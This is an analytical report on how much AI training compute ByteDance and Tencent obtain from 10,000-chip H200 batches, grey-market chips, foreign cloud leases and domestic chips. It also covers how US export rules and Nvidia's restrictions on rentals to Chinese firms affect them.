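Companies that could not get approval, or did not want to wait for it, could buy chips on the grey market, where traders sell outside Nvidia's authorised channels. Three people told Reuters that intermediaries had sent small quantities of H200s to the mainland by indirect routes, though they did not say how many.

These sales can break American rules, Chinese rules or both. A trader who buys an H200 in Malaysia and sends it to Shenzhen without a licence violates American export controls. If a company with an American licence takes its own chips from Hong Kong to the mainland without Beijing's approval, its main problem is with Chinese customs.

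C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, searched government records and trade data for evidence of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of them for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and the mainland through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That sum would buy only a few hundred H200s.

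The real trade is almost certainly much larger, as C4ADS acknowledges, because smugglers try not to leave records and the group counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. The group also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. That sum would buy more than 100,000 H200s, but imports into Southeast Asia are not evidence that the hardware went on to China.

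Nvidia has made some of these routes harder to use. In July it removed more than half of its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers, according to The Next Web. This should reduce smuggling, but it may also have raised prices for buyers who still relied on intermediaries.

### What grey-market prices suggest

By the end of October, a seller on the mainland was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, one person told Reuters. That was about three times the price a year earlier and came to 750,000 yuan (more than $110,000) per chip, including a share of the rest of the server. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered H200s from Nvidia in January at around $27,000 each.

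This is weak evidence of a market price. It comes from one person, and EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) points out that it was a quote, not a confirmed sale, so it may be more than anyone would pay.

A public record gives a lower figure. On 21 October, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an named a supplier for two H200 plug-in cards at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each. Eight cards would cost 3.5 million yuan. The plug-in card is slower than the version in eight-chip servers, and its price does not include a server, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The university is on BIS's Entity List, so it could not have bought the cards under the January rule. The record does not show whether the cards arrived or where they came from.

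Both prices are well above what licensed buyers reportedly paid, which suggests a real shortage of H200s on the mainland. But the global memory shortage that TechRepublic mentions may explain part of the increase. An H200 server contains a large amount of memory besides the memory on its chips, so more expensive memory would raise the server's price even if H200s were plentiful.

Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million), according to the same person. The US government does not license those chips for China. A B200 has about 2.3 times the computing speed of an H200, but the asking price was over three times as high, so some sellers evidently expected buyers to pay extra for newer chips.

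The H200's high prices on the mainland reflect import restrictions more than a worldwide shortage. Hundreds of thousands of H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong, close to buyers who would pay far more than Nvidia's price. If Beijing had let the chips enter the mainland freely, competition between sellers would have pushed the price there down.

The price gap also gives a rough idea of how valuable Beijing's approval had become. A batch of 10,000 H200s fills 1,250 servers, which would have cost about $1.1 billion at the October quote, three times as much as a year earlier. No company could have resold a whole batch at the October price, because the extra supply would have lowered it. Even so, a company that received a batch at Nvidia's price paid hundreds of millions of dollars less than the grey-market price.

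## What 10,000 H200 chips can train

Beijing reportedly allowed the H200s in so that China's leading developers could keep training advanced models. How much a batch of 10,000 helps depends on how much computation it can do before competitors advance.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Developers measure a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The total for a run is:

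number of chips × peak speed of each chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds

The European Union's AI Act uses the same formula, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies it stage by stage. The third term, utilisation, accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data or for one another. A well-run cluster can reach about 40% utilisation.

An H200's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days are 7.776 million seconds. A batch of 10,000 could therefore do:

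10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.776 million = 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 31 followed by 24 zeros. After 29 days, the batch would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for the EU's stricter rules on models with "systemic risk".

The result changes in proportion to each term:

| Numbers used | Utilisation | Length of run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 20% | 90 days | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit | 40% | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
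| 16-bit | 40% | 180 days | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit | 30% | 90 days | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit | 40% | 90 days | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |

Eight-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed, but developers usually keep the most sensitive calculations in 16 bits, so they get less than double in practice. DeepSeek already trains in 8-bit, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent could probably do the same, so the fourth row is a reasonable guess for a skilled team.

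Utilisation is the least certain term. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for Chinese developers' main training runs. That range is for the H800, an older Nvidia chip with slower links, so an H200 cluster should achieve somewhat higher utilisation. The Thomson team measured utilisation at each stage of training a small model and applied the results to its large one. The resulting estimate was about 2.2 times higher than it would have been with a flat 30%.

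Training for longer is the simplest way to put more computation into a model with the same chips, but Tencent was releasing a major version of its model about every two months in 2026. Competitors would have released several new models by the time a six-month training run finished.

### From FLOP to a model

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) counts two for the prediction and four for working backwards through the error.

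Most large models now use mixture of experts, which divides the parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Only these active parameters count in the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. *Limite 1B* (2026) follows this convention and stresses that the result is an estimate, not a measured total. The rule also omits the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text.

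Training a model with 50 billion active parameters takes about 300 billion FLOP per token, so the batch's 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to train one on about 100 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

A developer with three times the computing power that V4-Pro needed would probably build a larger model instead of finding three times as much text. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that about 120 tokens per active parameter may be best for some models of this kind. By that rule, 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would suit a model with roughly 200 billion active parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens.

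### How current models compare

The table shows how long 10,000 H200s would take to complete the main training runs of several current models, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers.

| Model | Developer | Estimated FLOP | Time on 10,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 7 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 28 days |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan (China) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 29 days |
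| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 2.2–2.4 × 10²⁵ | 64–70 days |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic (US) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 years |

The DeepSeek figures are the most reliable, because the company published both the active parameters and the number of tokens. Moonshot has not published the number of training tokens for K3, so Cunningham used the figure that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, disclosed for LongCat-2.0, which was more than 35 trillion, and estimated that K3 took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The six-FLOP rule gives slightly less. If Moonshot used twice as many tokens, K3 would have taken twice the computing power.

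The American figures are rougher. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but warns that its estimate relies on xAI's often vague public statements. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another forum post, gives the Mythos figure and says it "probably" applies to that model. The commenter on the earlier post reached the same number by assuming about 200,000 H100s, or their equivalent, running for three months with 8-bit numbers. Even in 8-bit, 10,000 H200s would need about five years to do that much computation.

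The conclusion would hold even if either figure were off by a factor of two or three. In 90 days, one batch could do about 6% of the computation used to train Grok 4, a model released in July 2025. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continues, the same chips could do only about 1% of the computation for the largest training run a year after Grok 4.

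### How K3 came close with less

K3 performed far better than its training compute would suggest, which complicates the comparison. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of long office projects. Moonshot ranked K3 behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall but ahead of every other model it tested, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*.

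One batch of H200s could complete a training run the size of K3's in about ten weeks. If the estimates are roughly right, Moonshot came close to matching the best American models with a small fraction of their training compute.

Better design explains part of this. K3 uses computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, Moonshot's previous generation, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Developers with fewer chips can also train on the output of stronger models, which is called distillation. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), distillation could narrow a compute gap severalfold but probably could not close a tenfold gap.

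That judgement dates from April, three months before K3, which is some evidence against it. But distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use, and the estimate for K3 leaves out its extensive reinforcement learning. American developers also keep improving their own methods, so a technique that saves computing power helps them too.

### What the total leaves out

The final training run uses a small part of the computing power needed to develop a model. Researchers first compare designs and data mixtures on smaller models, and some full-size runs fail or produce models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Over one-year periods, the share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers.

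The $5.576 million training cost that DeepSeek reported for V3 likewise excluded earlier research and experiments. A smaller final run may not mean less computing power overall. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI probably used more total computing power to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final run was smaller.

What one batch can train by itself depends heavily on these shares. If a fifth of the chips' time went to final runs, that would be 73 days a year, just enough to train one model of K3's size. A tenth would be 36 days, enough for one V4-Pro. A company that ran its experiments on other chips could use the H200s for final runs much more of the time.

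Reinforcement learning takes more of a cluster's time than its FLOP count suggests. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of only 5% to 20%, because the model spends most of this stage generating answers. At 10%, a month of reinforcement learning on 10,000 H200s would add about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 8% of the total for the 90-day run, while taking a third as long.

The amount of reinforcement learning varies greatly between models. MiniMax used 512 H800s for three weeks of reinforcement learning on its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). A batch of 10,000 H200s could in principle do that in about a day. For K3, Moonshot trained nine specialised "teacher" models and then combined their skills in one. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers for training and testing the model.

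### Memory and the network

A batch has enough memory to train very large models. At the common 16 bytes per parameter, training K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 45 terabytes, the memory of about 320 H200s. The batch could hold about 30 copies of the model, each trained on different data.

The harder problem is communication between the 40 servers that would hold each copy. In a mixture-of-experts model, a token may use groups of parameters, called experts, on several servers at almost every layer, and the network between servers is about nine times slower than the links inside them. DeepSeek had this problem when it trained V3 on H800s, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers to reduce the traffic.

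ByteDance has reportedly discussed a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, which would need about 70 servers per copy. If it used the same share of its parameters per token as K3 and trained on 35 trillion tokens, the main run would take about 115 days on one batch of 10,000 chips. The extra network traffic would probably lower utilisation and lengthen the run.

A chip failure can also stop the whole run while engineers restart it from the last saved version. The 40% in the worked example does not allow for such stops. If stops took up 15% of the 90 days, the total would fall to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. All these estimates assume that the 10,000 chips are in one cluster, which the reports on the August deliveries do not confirm.

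### The H200 against other chips

The table compares 16-bit speeds and shows how many of each chip would match the combined peak speed of 10,000 H200s.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 148 | 67,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 500 | 20,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | 12,700 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 10,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 4,400 |
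| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | about 2,500 | 4,000 |

Cunningham does not list the Huawei speeds directly, but they follow from his exchange rates between Ascend and Blackwell chips.

Ten thousand H20s would do about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, less than half of what V4-Pro needed.

Besides being faster, Blackwell is better suited to very large models because Nvidia sells it in racks that wire 72 chips directly together, whereas H200s come in groups of eight. Much of the traffic that would cross the slower network in an H200 cluster can stay inside one Blackwell rack.

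The 910C's specifications are close to the H200's, with 79% of its peak speed and 128 gigabytes of memory against 141. But the 910C cannot natively do the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek uses for training, so a developer who switches to 8-bit gets much more computing power from an H200. The newer 950DT supports this arithmetic but is slower in 16-bit, and Cunningham expected it to become available only in late 2026. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960, which would roughly match the H200's speed, at the end of 2027.

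### Why developers still prefer Nvidia for training

Peak speeds understate Nvidia's lead in training. Huawei reported utilisation of about 30% in a carefully tuned run on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. Cunningham estimates that failures, restarts and communication delays could leave a large domestic cluster making progress only 40% to 75% of the time. Inference suffers less from these problems, because a fault on one server does not hold up thousands of others.

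Cunningham calculates that, with such losses, a run of K3's size would need about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs to finish in 90 days. The formula gives about 7,800 H200s for the same run, or perhaps 9,000 allowing for failures. By these estimates, one H200 would do as much training work as about three 950DTs, although its peak speed is only twice as high.

Meituan has shown that large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible. It trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators and says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Cunningham thinks the chips were probably similar to Huawei's older 910B and estimates that the run took about 33 days. One batch of H200s could do the same computation in 29 days with a fifth as many chips.

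Meituan's engineers had to do a lot of extra work to train the model on Chinese chips. The chips had too little memory, so the engineers split the model across them in six ways, one of which they invented for this run. A developer using a different Chinese chip would have to repeat much of that work and also convert software written for Nvidia's CUDA. In independent tests, the finished model performed about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models.

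Other Chinese developers are also adopting domestic chips, but mostly for smaller or later stages of training. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reports that a growing number are trying them for earlier stages. According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for the later training of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes that Chinese companies still rarely use domestic chips for the main training of large models. One exception is GLM-Image, an image generator that Z.ai trained entirely on domestic chips.

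Published models also contain evidence of which chips their developers chose. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found numerical traces of Blackwell chips in six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, including K3. Earlier models from the same companies matched Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200. The traces show which hardware created the models' initial parameters. This suggests, but does not prove, that Blackwell chips also trained the models. Tom's Hardware had interpreted Moonshot's disclosures as evidence of export-grade Nvidia chips and an unnamed second supplier.

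If the traces reflect training, some Chinese developers competing with ByteDance and Tencent already use chips more than twice as fast as the H200.

Ascend chips could still free a company's H200s to do more of the main training run. The two kinds of chip are hard to combine in one synchronised run because they use different software and connections. But the company can use the Ascends to run experiments, handle user queries and generate the answers used in reinforcement learning. This division would also fit Beijing's reported condition that companies use H200s only for training, if that condition applied in August.

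### Frontier model, smaller model or research

A batch of 10,000 H200s is too small to train a frontier model, if "frontier" means the largest training runs. The batch would take years to match the computation used to train Grok 4, and the largest American developers have far more chips. One data centre that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the batch has about 1.4% of that site's computing power.

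Whether one batch of 10,000 chips can train a frontier model is a closer call if "frontier" refers to ability. A team as efficient as Moonshot's could do a K3-sized main training run on one batch in ten weeks, but it would have to run most of its experiments on other chips or accept making about one such model a year. Even then, the model would only match one from July 2026.

The batch is much better suited to training strong smaller models. If Tencent trained Hy4 flash, which has 12 billion active parameters, on 35 trillion tokens, the main run would take about a week. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, or about nine days on 10,000 chips.

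Such models have also become much more capable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model performs about as well as V4-Pro's with at most 16 billion active parameters, a third as many as V4-Pro uses. A company with one batch could train several models of that size in a year and still have most of the chips' time left for research.

For companies as large as ByteDance and Tencent, research and reinforcement learning are probably the best uses of 10,000 H200s. A test run of 10²³ FLOP would take all of them about seven hours, so a team could try more than a hundred ideas at that scale in a month. The main training run of a flagship model would occupy the chips for months, and could finish sooner on faster or more numerous chips elsewhere.

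## Where ByteDance and Tencent get the rest of their computing power

ByteDance and Tencent already had far more chips than the 10,000 H200s that each reportedly received in August. Neither company publishes an inventory, so the best public evidence comes from analysts' estimates, press reports about orders and leases, and filings by a company that rents chips to ByteDance.

### Earlier purchases from Nvidia

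The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia Hopper chips in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips*. The August delivery of 10,000 chips to each company was about 4% of that number.

For training, 4% is probably too low. Omdia's total includes the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's computing speed. Most of the 230,000 chips were probably H20s, because Chinese companies could not buy the faster Hopper chips without a licence. If all of them were H20s, they would be about as fast as 34,000 H200s, and 10,000 H200s would equal 29% of that. If half were H20s and the other half were as fast as the H200, the share would be about 8%.

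The batch matters less for inference than for training. The H20 has five-sixths of the H200's memory bandwidth, so 10,000 H200s would have about 5% of the bandwidth of 230,000 H20s. This is a good reason for a company to keep its H200s for training, whether or not Beijing requires it.

Omdia counted only one year's orders. ByteDance and Tencent also had older chips, and may have received more H20s before the US government stopped those sales in April 2025, so the August batch was a smaller share of their total chips than of the orders Omdia counted.

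The 2024 orders put both companies ahead of Meta (224,000 chips), Amazon (196,000) and Google (169,000), and behind only Microsoft (485,000). But American companies could buy the full-speed versions, and some also had large numbers of their own chips. Google had deployed 1.5 million of its own.

### Tencent's cancelled lease with Oracle

Both companies have also rented chips abroad, including Blackwell chips that they cannot legally buy. A cloud provider buys the chips, installs them in its own data centre and charges the customer to use them over a network.

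Tencent's largest known lease was with Oracle, the American software and cloud company. In 2026 Tencent signed a five-year agreement to use about 100,000 advanced chips in South-East Asia for about $7 billion, with about 30% paid upfront, according to *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026). Dina's information came from a Financial Times story by Zijing Wu, who also reported the August deliveries.

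The price works out at $14,000 per chip per year, or about $1.60 an hour. At that price, 10,000 chips would cost $700 million over five years. Buying 10,000 H200s costs an estimated $300 million to $400 million, but the buyer must also pay for the building, electricity and maintenance.

Dina does not name the type of chip, but says it is not available in China. The lease would have provided as much computing power as ten August batches if the chips were only as fast as the H200, or about 23 if they were B200s.

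The Financial Times reported on 4 November that Oracle had cancelled the deal after American officials raised concerns about it. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not answer its questions (Stan, 2026, *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*). If both stories are right, Tencent lost at least ten times as much computing power through the cancellation as it gained in August.

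### Leases with Nscale

Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power, has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent. The Financial Times reported the total around 1 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, while ByteDance's leases are in Norway and Iceland, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). Nscale also discussed a lease with Alibaba, but the companies do not appear to have completed it.

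Tencent's 6,000 GB300s would be about as fast as 15,000 H200s, or one and a half times as many as in an August batch. They would replace only a small part of the Oracle lease.

ByteDance rented 2,304 B200s in Norway, according to *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026). Together, they have roughly half the computing speed of an August batch. The size of ByteDance's Icelandic lease is less clear.

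The Norwegian lease is better documented than most of these deals. Nscale's customer on paper was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore that provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance in the papers for its US stock market listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). ByteDance could have other leases through subsidiaries that reporters have not yet connected to it.

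Chinese companies could together rent the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s through cloud services by 2027, according to a headline in ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026). The 20,000 H200s delivered in August would be 0.7% of that. But the forecast predates the American rule of 19 November, which could make much of this capacity unavailable.

### What the May clarification left open

The BIS clarification of 31 May restated a requirement from November 2023. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to another country, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

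The confusion began with the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule moved the older requirement to a different part of the export regulations, according to Holland & Knight (2026). When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS (2026) answered that it did, because the requirement predated the rule.

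The guidance covered exports to Chinese-owned companies, but renting does not involve such an export. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary could not import B200s without a licence, which officials would probably refuse. But Nscale, a British company, could install the same chips in Norway and rent them to that subsidiary. The guidance therefore made it harder for Chinese companies to own chips abroad but did not stop them from renting.

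It also let genuine operators of existing data centres keep using and servicing their chips until BIS told them otherwise, provided they followed the other export rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese-owned data centre that had already received chips might therefore have been able to keep running them.

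### The November rule on renting

The rule that took effect on 19 November closed much of this gap. It requires suppliers to have a licence above a limit of 12 million TPP, which about 330 B200s reach. ByteDance's 2,304 B200s in Norway are at about seven times the limit, and Tencent's planned 6,000 GB300s would be at least 20 times the limit.

Data centres that share work and data over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among connected sites. Providers already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one could face restrictions on future chip exports.

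Tencent's Indonesian deal has a second obstacle. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports, but Nscale is British, so it would need a licence for any GB300s that had not reached Indonesia when the rule took effect.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes an exemption for the recommendation systems of social media companies and online shops. ByteDance may benefit from it, because TikTok uses such a system to choose videos for each user. The company might be able to keep some foreign chips for this work, but the exemption would not cover training its Seed models. Officials might struggle to tell the two uses apart, since the same chips can do both.

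The rule could still change, because BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's legal claims about older leases "contestable", and the Financial Times had reported that export rules allowed leases such as Tencent's with Oracle.

### Nvidia's limits on cloud providers

Nvidia began restricting these rentals before the rule appeared. It told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to five people cited by the Financial Times on 3 November. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* that Nvidia's staff gave the instruction verbally and applied it only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

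The cap would have constrained Nscale in 2025, when ByteDance alone provided 73% of its revenue. A small provider can now take on a large Chinese customer only if it finds enough business elsewhere. Large American providers have many other customers and could stay under the cap more easily, but they are more exposed to pressure from Washington, as Oracle's cancellation suggests.

After the November rule took effect, some companies that sell Nvidia's chips told cloud providers that they would not supply chips if any of the computing power would go to Chinese companies, according to two people cited by CNBC. This condition is stricter than both Nvidia's cap and the American rule, which allows small amounts without a licence. The sellers may have decided that a complete ban was easier to check.

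The restrictions seem to have had some effect. After the rule took effect, thousands of B300s, another Blackwell chip, went on sale, many of which had been meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. If Chinese customers could still rent freely, providers would have had less reason to sell the chips or cut their prices. But the price drop is small, and other changes in supply and demand could explain part of it.

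ByteDance and Tencent can probably keep some of their existing leases until February, and longer if providers obtain licences, but they cannot count on large new ones. These limits made the H200s in mainland China more valuable, because a foreign cloud provider cannot switch them off.

### Orders for the RTX PRO 5500

ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have also ordered a weaker Nvidia product that American rules let them buy, the RTX PRO 5500 graphics card for powerful professional computers. They ordered more than 3 million cards at about $11,400 each, over $35 billion in total, according to a Reuters report of 20 October summarised in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026).

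They will probably receive far fewer. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told its partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of what they had requested. That would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. An equal split would give each company 50,000 to 100,000, but Reuters did not report how the orders were divided.

Nvidia's production plans also make full delivery impossible. Orders from all Chinese customers exceed 6 million cards, but another source said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million worldwide in 2027. Nvidia is expected to use much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC for Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips.

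As with the H200 orders in January, the companies may have asked for more than they needed, so 3 million is a poor measure of their demand. The lower estimate of 150,000 cards is also uncertain, because it depends on one person's account of what Nvidia told its partners.

The cards could not have helped either company in 2026, because Nvidia planned to send early samples in December and begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027. The companies intend to use them mainly for inference, since the cards are not designed for large training clusters. The cards would therefore do little to replace H200s directly, but they could handle users' queries and free faster chips for training.

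In 2025, Chinese companies showed little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they hoped Washington would allow something better. Their large orders a year later suggest that they had lost some of that hope or needed computing power more urgently. Downing (2026) concludes in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that renting abroad and buying permitted cards are both becoming less reliable.

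### Chinese chips

Both companies use Chinese chips, but neither publishes how many it has, and this is the largest unknown in any estimate of their computing power. James Mitchell's remark that Tencent needs a "surprisingly small number" of domestic chips for inference could mean that Tencent's software is efficient, that the company has few such chips, or both.

Tencent is under political pressure to use more Chinese chips. Senior officials from Guangdong, its home province, visited the company and urged it to support them, the Financial Times reported in its story on the Oracle cancellation. Tencent also faced pressure from Washington to rent fewer American chips.

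Tencent has also invested in a Chinese supplier, the AI chipmaker Enflame, whose shares nearly tripled when they began trading in Shanghai in September. The investment could help Tencent influence the design of Enflame's chips, but it does not show how many of them Tencent buys.

Both companies have also worked on their own chips. Tencent announced an inference chip called Zixiao in 2021. A company with hundreds of millions of users can design a chip around the calculations it performs most often, which may make inference cheaper. But it still needs a manufacturer, and American controls limit Chinese designers' access to the most advanced factories.

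The RTX PRO 5500 orders are indirect evidence that Chinese chips are in short supply. If ByteDance and Tencent could get enough domestic chips for inference, they would have less reason to order so many Nvidia graphics cards and wait until 2027 for a small fraction of them. Price and Nvidia's familiar software may also have influenced the orders.

ByteDance and Tencent compete for Chinese AI chips with state-funded data centres, which Beijing barred from using foreign ones about a year ago. The ban gives Chinese chipmakers reliable customers, but may leave fewer chips for private companies until production grows.

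### Spending

Tencent's cash flow was negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time in more than a decade, at minus 13.8 billion yuan ($2.06 billion). John Lo, its chief financial officer, blamed heavy spending on AI infrastructure and advance payments for computing power.

That shortfall is close to the $2.1 billion that Tencent was to pay Oracle upfront. The payment could explain much of the gap if Tencent made it in that quarter, but the reports do not give its date. The cash flow figure also differs from capital spending, which covers only long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers. That may exclude rent for another company's chips, so a company that leases heavily can spend much more on AI than its capital spending suggests.

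Martin Lau, Tencent's president, defended the investment, saying it had "clear downside protection". He may have meant that Tencent could rent out any computing power it did not need. Executives said the company would use new capacity first to train larger Hunyuan models, then to run them, and later perhaps to serve Tencent Cloud customers.

ByteDance is privately owned and, unlike Tencent, does not publish quarterly accounts, so its orders are a better guide to its spending. If it placed a third of the RTX PRO 5500 orders, its share would be worth about $12 billion, enough to buy at least 30 batches of H200s at the estimated price. Both companies could evidently afford more than one batch, so they were limited more by permission to buy and import the chips than by money.

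### The known sources compared

The H200 equivalents below compare 16-bit computing speed.

| Source | Quantity | H200 equivalent | Status in early December 2026 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August deliveries | About 10,000 H200s each | 10,000 each | Reportedly delivered | Moderate: one newspaper's unnamed sources, consistent with Nvidia's sales |
| Hopper orders in 2024 | About 230,000 each | 34,000 each if all were H20s; more otherwise | Probably mostly delivered | Moderate: an analyst's estimate, with an unknown mix of chips |
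| ByteDance's lease in Norway | 2,304 B200s | About 5,200 | Provider needs a licence by 17 February to continue, unless an exemption applies | Fairly high: company filings support the press reports |
| Tencent's lease in Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s | About 15,000 | Planned; probably needs licences | Moderate: unnamed sources |
| Tencent's lease with Oracle | About 100,000 chips | At least 100,000 if as fast as the H200 | Reportedly cancelled | Moderate: unnamed sources; Reuters could not verify the cancellation |
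| RTX PRO 5500 orders, with Alibaba | More than 3 million ordered; 150,000 to 300,000 may arrive | Unknown | Commercial deliveries due from early 2027 | Moderate for the orders; low for the number that will arrive |
| Chinese and in-house chips | Not published | Unknown | In use | High that the companies use Chinese chips; no reliable quantity |
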